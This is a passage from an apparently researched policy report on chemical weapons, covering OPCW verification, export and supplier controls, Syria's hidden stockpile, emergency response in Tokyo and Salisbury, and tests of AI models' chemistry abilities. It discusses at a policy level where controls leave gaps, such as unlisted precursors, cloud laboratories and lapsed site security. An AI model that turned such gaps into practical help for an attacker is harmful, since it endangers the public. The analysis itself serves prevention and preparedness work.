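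|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developed or used primarily as weapons | Few or none | Warfare agents such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard |
| 2 | Usable in making weapons | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Precursors with specialised industrial uses |
| 3 | Usable in making weapons | Significant, in large commercial quantities | Bulk industrial chemicals, including phosgene |

Companies report their work with scheduled chemicals to their own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), these declarations cover activities in the past year, planned production at Schedule 1 facilities, and expected activity at plants that handle Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Governments also declare their imports and exports, so the OPCW can compare both countries' reports of the same trade.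 They must also declare some plants that handle no scheduled chemicals but might be able to make materials for weapons.

Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate. By the end of August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year since 1997. They had also made 3,518 visits related to chemical weapons themselves, for example to watch governments destroy them.

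A government that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit. No government has requested one in the 28 years since the treaty took effect. Governments may fear retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. With that record, the threat of an inspection can't be much of a deterrent.

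The Convention has worked very well against the arsenals that governments admitted to having. The OPCW has confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tons of declared weapons, and the 14 states that declared production facilities, 97 in total, have destroyed them or converted them to peaceful use. Four states remain outside the treaty. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed but has not ratified it. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with them.

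Diplomats designed these checks mainly to stop governments from building arsenals. The reporting thresholds for plants suit industrial production and far exceed all the sarin Aum ever made. A clandestine laboratory would also be undeclared, so it would not be on inspectors' lists of sites to visit.

### Laws, licences and suppliers

The Convention reaches small groups through domestic law. Each member must make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids governments to do. It must also ensure that people use toxic chemicals and their precursors, including unlisted ones, only for permitted purposes.

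About a third of OPCW members have a known or possible gap in their laws on these basic measures. In a note on counter-terrorism, the OPCW (2026) counts 131 members that have reported laws covering all the measures, 36 that have reported laws covering only some, and 26 that have either reported no such law or sent no information. In the Middle East, where the Islamic State made and used sulfur mustard, the OPCW found full legislation in only 14 of the 24 countries that belong to the UN conference.

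Without the required laws, police who found signs of nerve agent production could be as powerless as Japan's police were in 1994, although they might be able to use laws on terrorism or poisons. Even countries that have all the required laws may not enforce them.

The gap is closing slowly. In the year to February 2026, the OPCW reviewed draft laws from five countries, and the Marshall Islands adopted its law two months after a delegation visited the OPCW's headquarters. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state, including the four outside the Convention, to keep chemical weapons away from non-state groups and to control the materials for making them.

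Britain, for example, has made these duties routine. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes a national authority that handles declarations, inspections and licences. The government must report to Parliament on this work every year. Under a separate law, the Poisons Act, members of the public need a licence to acquire certain dangerous substances, and sellers must report suspicious transactions.

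Export controls add another check. In 1985, after Iraq used foreign chemicals to make its weapons, several governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their rules. Its members, now about forty, agree on which chemicals and equipment a company needs a licence to export. Their list of precursors is longer than the Convention's. The group is informal, so each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

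Reports from suppliers may be the most useful protection against a small group, because a seller can notice things that a list of chemicals cannot capture, such as a customer with no believable reason for an order. In 2011 a supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas who was planning a bombing. The same kind of report could expose someone trying to make a poison. The arrest in the German ricin case of 2018 reportedly followed a tip about the suspect's online purchases.

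These cases show that watching purchases can expose a plot, but nobody knows how often it does. The two brothers in Sydney whom the Islamic State coached had already obtained some of their chemicals when police arrested them. A count of successful reports would also leave out the orders that no seller found suspicious.

Large chemical companies usually have staff who know the rules, but small distributors may not, so the OPCW is preparing "Know Your Customer" guidelines for smaller businesses and countries with limited resources. Experts agreed on a draft in Nairobi in February 2025, and a wider group reviewed it that December. The OPCW also held 37 training events on chemical safety and security in 2025 for just over 700 people, which is a small programme for a trade that exists in almost every country.

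An attacker might also steal a chemical from a site that stores it. In 2007 the United States began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required companies with large amounts of certain chemicals to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. About 3,200 sites that the department considered high-risk also had to adopt security plans and admit inspectors. The department checked the names of people with access to those sites against a terrorist watchlist.

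The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator blocked the extension, and two years later Congress had still not renewed it. Companies could keep their security plans voluntarily, and other safety laws still applied, but the department could no longer demand a plan, inspect a site under the programme or run the watchlist checks. Any plan that relies on monitoring to contain the effects of AI has to allow for the possibility that a control will end for reasons unrelated to whether it worked.

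### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, weeks after the sarin attack on Ghouta, while the United States was threatening airstrikes. It declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, which an international operation removed from the country. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified that all of the declared agents had been destroyed. Inspectors also confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

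Syria's declaration was incomplete, and from 2014 the OPCW kept a list of its gaps and contradictions, which grew to 26 issues. Inspectors had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared, or whose fate nobody could verify.

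The government also kept using chemical weapons. Four OPCW investigations have blamed Syria's armed forces for attacks, and another blamed the Islamic State. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, but they never demanded a challenge inspection. Russia, Assad's ally, used its UN Security Council veto in 2017 to block the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation.

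The inspectors had therefore recognised early that something was wrong, but they lacked access to the hidden sites and had no way to make the Syrian government cooperate. Better analysis of Syria's declarations, with or without AI, would have given them more questions to ask, but the government was determined not to answer.

Assad's fall in December 2024 gave the inspectors much better access. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. Its teams have found chemical warfare agents in deteriorating buried barrels. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

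In January 2026, inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to assess 75 undeclared cylinders and a number of large precursor containers, but the cylinders were gone and more than a dozen of the containers were empty. Syrian officials told the OPCW that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, and the government opened an investigation. The OPCW considers the diversion of chemical weapons or related materials to non-state groups an acute risk. A group that acquired finished weapons would not need to buy precursors or make an agent, so suppliers would have no order to report.

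Syria has made partial progress since then. The news agency AP reported that in July 2026 the OPCW restored the country's voting rights and approved a plan to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile, including materials used to make a nerve agent. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration ever to be possible. One reason is that Israel bombed some of the sites after Assad fell.

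The Convention still achieved something in Syria. If the 1,300 tons of declared chemicals had stayed there, Assad's forces could have used them, or insurgents could have captured some. The Islamic State took over large parts of the country in 2014, the same year that ships carried the chemicals away.

### A shortage of money

In October 2026, Koblentz warned that the US halt in funding threatened the search for chemical weapons and their destruction. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general, had just visited Damascus. A month later, she told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The main reason was unpaid American dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Dallafior told her staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of weapons in Syria might have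 to stop as well.

The shortfall is about €21 million, which is small for a large government but not for the OPCW. It comes at a bad time, because inspectors finally have a Syrian government that helps them. Someone else could still find any weapons they have not yet secured.

The shortage would have little immediate effect on someone trying to buy precursors in a country with strong controls, where police and licensing offices don't depend on the OPCW. Countries that rely on the OPCW for training and help with drafting laws would lose more, and their controls on small groups are likely to be the weakest.

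### Design software and remote laboratories

During 2025, at the request of the OPCW's director-general, a temporary group of 15 experts studied the risks and opportunities of AI for the Convention, in areas ranging from planning chemical synthesis to training inspectors. They published their findings in March 2026 as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The group finds that AI tools can now help chemists plan how to make a molecule and predict its properties, which reduces the time and expertise needed for planning. Some companies offer such tools with little or no check on who uses them, and other tools are free to download. The group's evidence on this point comes mostly from published reviews. It does not estimate how much the tools would help a novice, or how many more people could make an agent by using them.

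The group also studied laboratories that people can use remotely. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the operator's robots carry out the experiment. RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also analyses each result and chooses the next experiment. Universities and companies use both kinds for legitimate research, and these laboratories can give scientists access to equipment they could not afford themselves.

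A customer of a remote laboratory may never buy or touch a chemical. The group warns that someone who combined such laboratories with AI planning tools could, in principle, design and make a complex molecule without handling precursors or operating equipment. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would then give "only a partial picture".

This is a good reason to extend monitoring to remote laboratories, but it does not make monitoring useless. The operator of a cloud laboratory still has to buy chemicals, and it is a business with staff, records and legal duties. A careful operator could also be better placed than a supplier to notice a dangerous project, because it sees every step a customer requests, while a supplier may see only a single order. The group mentions that digital records could make experiments more transparent, but only if operators design and manage their systems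 for that purpose.

Remote laboratories are also limited by quantity, because they exist mainly for experiments, which need only small amounts. They might save a group time by showing whether an idea works, but the group would still have to produce the agent and release it. The risk will grow if the laboratories start to offer larger-scale production to customers they have not checked.

The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so the group's 16 recommendations are mostly about watching developments, sharing information and improving the OPCW's own work. The group wants the OPCW to follow progress in automated laboratories and to keep a list of companies that sell AI planning tools, so it can warn them about misuse. It also proposes a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a planning platform. It discusses identity checks, filters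 against especially hazardous designs, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release, which companies could adopt but the OPCW can't require.

The most concrete proposal concerns the paperwork countries send to the OPCW. Roughly 90 countries submit declarations, in six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. A declaration can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff have to type this information into a database, which takes time and introduces mistakes. As a result, the OPCW lacks the organised data it needs to spot trends and inconsistencies easily.

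The group recommends an AI system that would read and translate the declarations and enter their contents in a searchable database. Staff would check every record, and the system would keep each original exactly as the government submitted it. The OPCW would start with a small trial. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has begun developing similar tools on computers not connected to outside networks.

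Such a system could quickly show, for example, that one country had declared exporting more of a chemical than its partner had declared importing. The mismatch might be a clerical error, or some of the chemical might have gone missing, and inspectors would have more time to find out which. The improvement would be worth making even if no attacker ever used AI.

Lack of money could again be the obstacle. The group wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers and modernise its computers, but eight months after the group's report appeared, the OPCW could not cover its ordinary costs. Unpaid dues from the United States, which had helped to pay for the group's work, caused most of the shortage.

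### Can fixed lists keep up?

Jogalekar (2025) argues in *The Sarin shortcut* that AI will outpace the Convention's schedules. On this account, lone attackers have used crude plant toxins rather than nerve agents because nerve agent precursors are scarce and closely watched. AI tools could weaken that protection by suggesting unlisted substances that would serve the same purpose. Governments update the lists by consensus, often after someone has been harmed, while software can examine huge numbers of molecules quickly.

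Jogalekar's main example of delay is Novichok, the family of nerve agents that Russian operatives used against Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018. These nerve agents were not listed in Schedule 1 until June 2020, 27 months after the attack and about 28 years after the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the secret programme that had developed them.

In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent closely related to the newly listed ones. The OPCW found that the new entries did not cover it.

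The OPCW nevertheless treated the poisoning as the use of a chemical weapon. This supports the usual reply to Jogalekar, which is that the general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals, so an attacker gains no legal advantage by choosing one. Chlorine is not in any of the schedules, yet investigators have repeatedly held Syria's forces responsible for using it as a weapon.

The reply is correct about the law, but a practical problem remains. Courts and investigators can apply the ban once they have evidence of intent. Customs officers and suppliers usually have no such evidence, so they need a list to know which of the thousands of chemicals in ordinary trade deserve a closer look. If an attacker chose an unlisted chemical, the purchase would still be part of a crime, but it might go unnoticed until too late.

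Jogalekar is less convincing about how much precursor controls have achieved so far. Few lone attackers have tried to make nerve agents, but a lack of skill or interest could also explain this. Jogalekar also assumes that delivering a nerve agent takes no specialised methods. Aum's failures suggest otherwise, and dispersal would remain difficult even if AI made every precursor easy to replace. Jogalekar predicts only that AI will make nerve agent attacks marginally more likely, and accepts that mass casualties may not follow.

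Jogalekar wants the OPCW to turn its schedules into "living lists" that it updates continuously with AI. The lists would give more weight to what a chemical does in the body and less to its structural resemblance to known agents. The OPCW's experts recommend similar research, in which staff would use AI to look for unlisted chemicals of concern and for weaknesses in the current checks. The experts also discuss large language models at some length, which answers Jogalekar's complaint that a 2025 OPCW report mentioned them only once.

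Publishing the results of this kind of research could help attackers as much as inspectors. The OPCW could share them only with national authorities, but many of the people who need to recognise suspicious orders work for private companies. Many precursors have ordinary uses, so each addition to the lists also means more paperwork for legitimate buyers and more harmless orders for officials to examine. If the lists became too long, important warnings would be harder to find.

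Defenders of the Convention also point out that inspectors can use AI themselves. One example is the plan to digitise declarations, but this would mostly benefit governments and declared industry. Software that finds contradictions in declarations will not find a small group that has never declared anything. Supplier reporting is more promising for finding such groups, because a seller can question a strange order whether or not the chemical is on a list. But sellers need to know what to look for and have somewhere to report it, and both depend on national systems that many countries have not completed.

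Even a perfect list would help little with chemicals that industry uses in bulk, because no government could treat every purchase of chlorine as suspicious. Keeping such chemicals away from attackers depends more on guarding the sites that store them and noticing when any go missing, which was the purpose of the American programme that lapsed in 2023.

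## How far emergency response reduces deaths

If an attacker gets past suppliers and police and releases a chemical, emergency services can still save some of the people exposed. Someone first has to recognise that a poison is making people ill. Police and fire crews then warn others, move them away and close off the area. Crews decontaminate the victims, mostly by undressing and washing them, to prevent further harm to them and anyone near them. Paramedics and hospitals treat the injured, and doctors may need to follow up survivors for years.

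Identifying the chemical and treating patients overlap, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for a laboratory result. For nerve agents, treatment means keeping the patient breathing and giving antidotes such as atropine, which counters some of the poison's effects.

Little evidence exists on how many deaths each step prevents. Bourassa, Paquette-Raynard and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, looked for studies of the care victims received between the scene of an attack and admission to hospital. They found 2,301 papers, but only four met their criteria. All four concerned sarin, and none fully described treatment before hospital. The team had planned to combine the results statistically but had too little data. Any judgement therefore has to rely on a few well-documented attacks.

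### Tokyo's hospitals in 1995

St Luke's International Hospital is about 400 metres from Tsukiji subway station. At 8:16 on the morning of Aum's sarin attack, the fire department told the hospital of an explosion on the subway, according to *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*. Patients soon began arriving on foot, by taxi and by ambulance.

St Luke's saw 641 people that day. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, reports that five arrived after their heart or breathing had stopped. Two of the five died and three recovered completely. The hospital admitted another 106 people with mild to moderate symptoms and sent the rest home after six hours of observation. According to *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo*, an early report by outside observers, most admitted patients could leave within two days, but a few of the severe cases had brain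 damage from lack of oxygen.

The doctors at St Luke's almost certainly saved the three who recovered, and perhaps some of the others they admitted. Most of the remaining patients would probably have lived without treatment. Across the whole attack, *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) counts 54 people with severe injuries and 980 with moderate ones, while more than 5,000 sought help. About one in a hundred of those who sought help was severely injured, so much of the hospitals' job was to find those people quickly in a frightened crowd.

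Many people who helped the victims also fell ill, because nobody had decontaminated the patients. *Lessons Learned from the Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack*, by Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, gives figures for ambulance staff and for St Luke's Hospital. *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995) covers the doctors at Keio University Hospital.

| Staff | How many had symptoms |
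|---|---|
| Ambulance staff sent to the attack | 135 of 1,364 (10%) |
| Medical staff at St Luke's | 23% |
| Doctors in the Keio emergency room | 13 of 15 (87%) |

The Keio doctors noticed their symptoms at the same time, while trying to revive two patients. None of the affected staff in Tokyo died. But a bystander who had tried to revive a victim at the scene was in cardiac arrest when she reached St Luke's.

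Hospitals need their own place to decontaminate people, even if the fire service sets up washing points at the scene. In one count, first responders brought in only 99 of the 640 patients at St Luke's, so most of the others would probably have bypassed any washing point in the stations. In *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), doctors at St Luke's recommended decontamination facilities for every hospital in Japan, along with protective suits and masks, better ventilation in emergency rooms, and a system for calling in extra staff.

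The Keio staff waited six hours for confirmation that the poison was sarin. Okumura's team attributes much of the confusion in Tokyo to the fire service, police, city government and hospitals all acting independently. In a companion paper on the ambulance response, also called *The Tokyo subway sarin attack*, Okumura and colleagues criticise a legal rule that kept crews from inserting a breathing tube without a doctor's supervision. They also call for protective clothing for crews and mobile decontamination units for public organisations. Japan has since created a specialist team for severe chemical incidents, and an office under the prime minister runs drills for the organisations that would have to work together.

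Follow-up developed more slowly. The doctors at St Luke's wanted the government to organise long-term monitoring of survivors. The Recovery Support Center, a non-profit and the largest organisation supporting the victims, offers them annual health checks. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* draws on ten years of these checks, but the study started five years after the attack, so it can't show how the survivors' health changed before then.

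### Salisbury and Amesbury in 2018

On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer reached them within about three minutes of receiving the call. Paramedics soon followed and suspected an opiate overdose, which was common in the city and can look very similar to nerve agent poisoning, according to the public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025).

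One paramedic gave Skripal atropine by mistake after someone knocked over a bag of medicines. Hughes thinks this may have done some good.

That evening, police and a doctor separately searched for Skripal's name online and learned that he was a former Russian intelligence officer, which made them consider a deliberate attack. Early on Tuesday, about a day and a half after the collapse, tests strongly suggested a nerve agent or something similar. Responders would probably have taken longer to recognize the poisoning if the victims had had no obvious enemies.

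Neither Yulia Skripal nor her father could breathe unaided when they arrived at the hospital. She stayed for just over five weeks and he stayed for just over ten. Hughes concludes that they would have died without a very high level of care. They also had the advantage of being almost the only casualties. One of the hospital's doctors had some training in chemical incidents, and the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles away, advised on treatment.

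The nerve agent also injured police officers. Three officers searched Skripal's house that night in protective suits, masks, goggles and gloves. One of them, Nick Bailey, probably poisoned himself when he adjusted his steamed-up goggles, and spent about 16 days in intensive care. Another officer stayed outside but fell ill after taking back a torch and a camera he had lent his colleagues. Protective equipment helps, but people have to use it perfectly when they may not know what they are dealing with.

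The attackers had thrown away a perfume bottle containing more of the agent. A local man, Charlie Rowley, found it and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, in nearby Amesbury on June 30. She collapsed soon after using it. Her heart stopped for about 30 minutes, and her brain injury was unsurvivable by the time paramedics arrived. She died on July 8.

Rowley fell ill in the same flat that afternoon. The ambulance crew reached him about five minutes after the emergency call, remembered the Skripals and put on protective clothing. They gave him atropine, and he survived. An expert told the inquiry that this treatment may have been key to saving his life. No antidote could have helped Sturgess by the time a crew reached her. But she and Rowley received different doses of the nerve agent, so comparing their cases doesn't prove that the antidote saved him.

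The police who came to the flat knew that Rowley used drugs and decided that drugs explained the incident. They went in without full protective equipment, although the paramedics suspected a nerve agent. Hughes finds that police and paramedics should have received a clear warning after March that nerve agent poisoning and drug poisoning have easily confused symptoms. He also finds that the lack of a warning did not contribute to Sturgess's death.

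Deciding what to tell the public was harder. A week after the attack on the Skripals, officials advised people who had visited the same pub or restaurant to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings. To reassure people, they added that this applied to fewer than 500 visitors, but some residents took the number as a sign of how many people were in danger. Officials also considered telling the public not to pick up unfamiliar objects, but apparently decided against it because they feared a panic and thought trained assassins were unlikely to leave the poison lying around.

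Hughes considers that decision reasonable at the time, though he criticises officials for keeping no record of it. The warning would have had to cover everywhere the attackers might have been, including much of London, and nobody can know whether it would have saved Sturgess. Officials did give the warning after she was poisoned. In a statement quoted by The Independent, her family's side objected that the published report does not explain how the government will prevent such a death in future.

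The clean-up took almost a year. UK Defence Journal's *Clean up work underway in Salisbury* describes how teams tested each site, removed items that might be contaminated, cleaned the rest with chemicals and tested again. A group of government scientists had to approve the results before anyone could use the site. Nine sites were in Salisbury and three were in Amesbury. Defra's *Clean up work completed in Salisbury* announced on March 1, 2019 that the last Salisbury site, Skripal's house, was safe.

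ITV News' *Salisbury set to be declared Novichok-free following Skripal poisoning* (2019) reports 5,000 test samples from the Salisbury cleanup, while Chemistry World reports more than 7,000. Chemistry World also reports that workers spent over 12,800 hours in protective equipment and filled 28 shipping containers with contaminated waste. The vehicles destroyed included eight from the ambulance service and 16 from the police.

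The whole response to the Novichok poisoning cost about £30 million, excluding the Metropolitan Police's investigation, according to Police Professional's *Response to Novichok poisoning cost £30 million*. The Ministry of Defence spent £10.9 million of this on staff to make the sites safe and £6.7 million on equipment and materials. The local police force spent more than £7 million in the first six months. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, puts the cost of clearing the sites in Salisbury alone at about £12 million.

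That is a lot of money for an attack that killed one person. The attack also shows that chemical harm does not always fade quickly. A gas thins out in the open air, but the liquid in the bottle was still deadly almost four months later. The harm stayed within a small area, which is consistent with the containment argument, but keeping it there took a great deal of expensive work.

### How quickly an antidote can arrive

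The United States stores nerve agent antidotes around the country under a programme called CHEMPACK. The US health department's page *CHEMPACK* explains that the main national stockpile can take 12 hours to respond, which is too long after a chemical attack. State and local governments have few or no antidotes of their own.

ASPR, the federal agency responsible for the Chempack programme, counts 1,974 containers, and more than 90% of the population is within an hour of one. Local officials can open them without asking the federal government. Each container holds enough antidote to treat 454 or 1,000 people, depending on its type, according to Upstate's *Chempack Fast Facts*, a hospital policy summary from New York State. The national total is therefore enough for between about 900,000 and two million people, far more than any terrorist chemical attack has injured.

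How quickly antidotes reach patients matters more than how many are stockpiled. Lee, a US Air Force doctor, writes that symptoms can begin within seconds of inhaling sarin, although they may take up to 18 hours to appear after skin contact. A container of antidotes an hour away can't save someone who stops breathing in the first few minutes, but it can help people who get worse more slowly and keep a hospital from running out.

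Delivery may also take longer than an hour. FEMA warns that most jurisdictions lack effective plans for moving the drugs, and that the containers include no protective equipment for the people who would use them. The coverage figure measures only how far away the antidotes are, so realistic drills are needed to find out how long they would take to reach a patient.

The programme has also stopped growing. NPAIHB's *CHEMPACK Essentials Training* (2024) tells health workers that a new site can get a container only if another gives one up. Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal, criticises the programme for not changing while the country has added 30 million residents, most of them in the south and west. Fast-growing cities may therefore have less protection per person than the national figure suggests.

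Putting antidotes in ambulances avoids much of the delay. By 2018 many British ambulances carried an injector loaded with nerve agent antidotes, which is why Rowley's crew could treat him at once. An ambulance can carry enough for only a few patients, so larger stores are still needed.

Quick detection is harder to arrange. In June 2018 a doctor at Salisbury's hospital, who had helped treat the Skripals, had to ask the defence laboratory whether rapid screening kits were still available, and he sent blood samples to a laboratory in Birmingham. If this hospital could not confirm a second case on site, few others could have. Paramedics and doctors have to start treatment when they only suspect poisoning, so training them to recognise the symptoms may save more lives than a more sensitive instrument that only specialists have.

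Britain has closed the training gaps Hughes identified, and Counter Terrorism Policing's *Statement regarding the Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report* describes the police as more capable than in 2018. That description is plausible because the police have now dealt with a real attack, but it is their own assessment.

### Hospitals in war zones

Bourassa and colleagues include one study of the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus. The researchers had to rely on videos posted online, nearly all of uncertain authenticity. The videos showed medical workers treating about 130 victims in makeshift facilities. The workers had oxygen, atropine and some breathing equipment, but did not use standard monitors for oxygen levels, blood pressure or heart rhythm. The researchers saw no sign of the injectors that let a rescuer give an antidote in seconds.

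After the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, a charity hospital in the same province admitted 17 patients, described in *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun*. All were short of oxygen, but more than four-fifths were fully conscious when they arrived. In Tokyo, St Luke's received five people whose heart or breathing had already stopped. The Syrian hospital may have seen milder cases partly because the worst affected died before reaching it, although some may have been treated elsewhere.

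Poorer countries are likely to have some of the same problems even in peacetime. A patient like Yulia Skripal needs a ventilator, drugs and skilled nurses for weeks, and would probably die in a hospital without a spare intensive care bed. A country that bought a large stock of antidotes would still need ambulances to deliver them and staff who knew when to use them. War makes all of this harder because fighting can block roads and destroy hospitals.

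Emergency response is unequal across countries, which weakens the case for relying on it to contain the harm from AI. People can download the same AI models in a country with few ambulances as in Britain, but victims of a chemical attack there can't expect the same treatment.

### Which measures would still work if attackers knew more

Emergency crews do the same work wherever an attacker's knowledge came from, but that knowledge may affect which chemical the attacker uses. Measures that help against many poisons are therefore a safer investment than those that work against only one family of poisons.

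| Measure | What it helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people and closing off the area | Almost any toxic release | Someone has to recognise the danger first |
| Removing clothes and washing | Most chemicals that stay on skin or clothing | Many victims go straight to hospital |
| Protective equipment for staff | Most toxic chemicals | One mistake can expose the wearer |
| Breathing support and intensive care | Most serious poisonings | Beds and trained staff run out |
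| Nerve agent antidotes | Nerve agents and similar pesticides | The worst affected need them within minutes |

The Skripals' recovery is encouraging. Doctors in Salisbury had no experience of nerve agents, and Hughes heard that the effects of Novichoks are probably harder to counter than those of some older agents. Intensive care still kept both patients alive long enough for their bodies to recover. Such care would also help victims of a poison with no antidote, if they reached hospital in time.

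Breathing support, washing facilities and protective suits are also useful after factory leaks and pesticide poisonings, so a hospital that buys them for a terrorist attack has not wasted its money if none happens. Treating these other cases also gives its staff some practice. Specialised antidotes are worth stocking too, particularly in ambulances, but they would do nothing for people exposed to chlorine.

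All these measures become less effective as the number of victims or attacks grows. After the Salisbury attack, Wiltshire's police brought in officers from up to 40 other forces, and hundreds of military specialists helped to clean up. The same people could not have responded in five cities at once. A country that expected several attacks close together would have to equip and train its ordinary ambulance crews and emergency departments, because it would soon run out of specialists.

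## Tests of AI models in chemistry and reports of misuse

The number of attacks that police and emergency services should prepare for depends partly on how much AI models help people who could not otherwise make a chemical weapon. Evidence comes from researchers' controlled tests of the models and from cases in which police or AI companies caught people who had used them in real plots. Most of the tests concern biology, so evidence about chemistry is harder to find.

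### A list of molecules from 2022

The link between AI and chemical weapons first drew wide attention after a drug-discovery model generated 40,000 molecules in six hours. The model, which was not a chatbot, belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, and normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set it to search for toxic molecules instead. They reported the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

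The list included VX, some other known warfare agents, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic. The inclusion of known agents suggests that the predictions were better than random. But Urbina's team made none of the molecules, so nobody learned whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted, or toxic at all.

*General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes chemistry as a field in which every prediction needs experimental proof. One reason is that results can depend on unrecorded conditions, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory. Another is that chemists rely on tacit knowledge to anticipate and fix problems, and little of that knowledge is in the data from which software learns.

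Finding a usable weapon among thousands of candidates would take a well-equipped laboratory years of work, which a state might consider worthwhile. A small group has little reason to try, because known agents are already toxic enough for its purposes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the limits of fixed chemical lists than of what an amateur could do.

### What each kind of test measures

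Most later tests are of general-purpose chatbots. The simplest are sets of science questions, which researchers can give to each new model and to human specialists. In an expert review, specialists work with the model for some time and judge whether its advice is accurate and useful. Only a comparison trial, in which some people have access to the model and others do not, measures uplift directly.

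| Test | What it measures | How far it is from a real weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model gives correct answers | Very far, because nobody has to act on the answers |
| Expert review | Whether specialists find the advice accurate and useful | Far, because nobody makes anything and specialists notice mistakes that a novice would miss |
| Trial of written plans | Whether people plan better with AI than without it | Far, because experts can only estimate whether a plan would work |
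| Trial of safe laboratory work | Whether people with AI complete practical tasks more often | Closer, but still without dangerous materials, secrecy, large quantities or a release |

Developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testing this version gives a better idea of what the model can do and what a thief could do with a stolen copy. People who use the public version also face refusals and monitoring.

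### What the British government found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so even the newest is over a year old.

AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. They cover general knowledge, laboratory techniques and experimental design. Human specialists, most of them with doctorates, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best models beat the biologists' score by about 60%, reaching roughly 61%. Their performance in chemistry lagged behind but was catching up quickly.

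Part of that gap may come from the difference between the human scores. A model score of 61% in both subjects would be 60% higher than the biologists' score but only 27% higher than the chemists'.

Some of the questions are about working out why an experiment went wrong. On these, the chemists scored 38% and the biologists 44%, and every leading model AISI tested by late 2025 did better than the experts. The most widely quoted result, a lead of almost 90%, appears to be for biology, because AISI gives it beside the biologists' score.

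Aum's chemists could not safely ask outsiders for help with troubleshooting. But the test questions describe the problem, whereas a novice may not notice the detail that matters or know how to describe it. Photographs could help with this. In mid-2025 AISI first saw models beat experts on questions about images from laboratory work, though the tasks were largely biological.

AISI's comparison trials are harder to apply to chemistry. In one trial, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. The effect is large, but the task was biological and involved only writing.

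AISI also found that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI does not separate chemistry from biology in these results. The novices who consulted the model more may have been more careful workers, so the correlation doesn't show how much the model contributed.

### Anthropic's chemistry results

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, has a one-paragraph section on chemical risks. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons tried out the model. Anthropic reports that their findings resembled those of the biology reviewers but gives no scores.

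The biology reviewers had found the model very good at bringing together published research. It was weaker at new approaches, and it often failed to tell feasible plans from infeasible ones. Anthropic also ran two biological comparison trials and a series of automated tests, and published the results.

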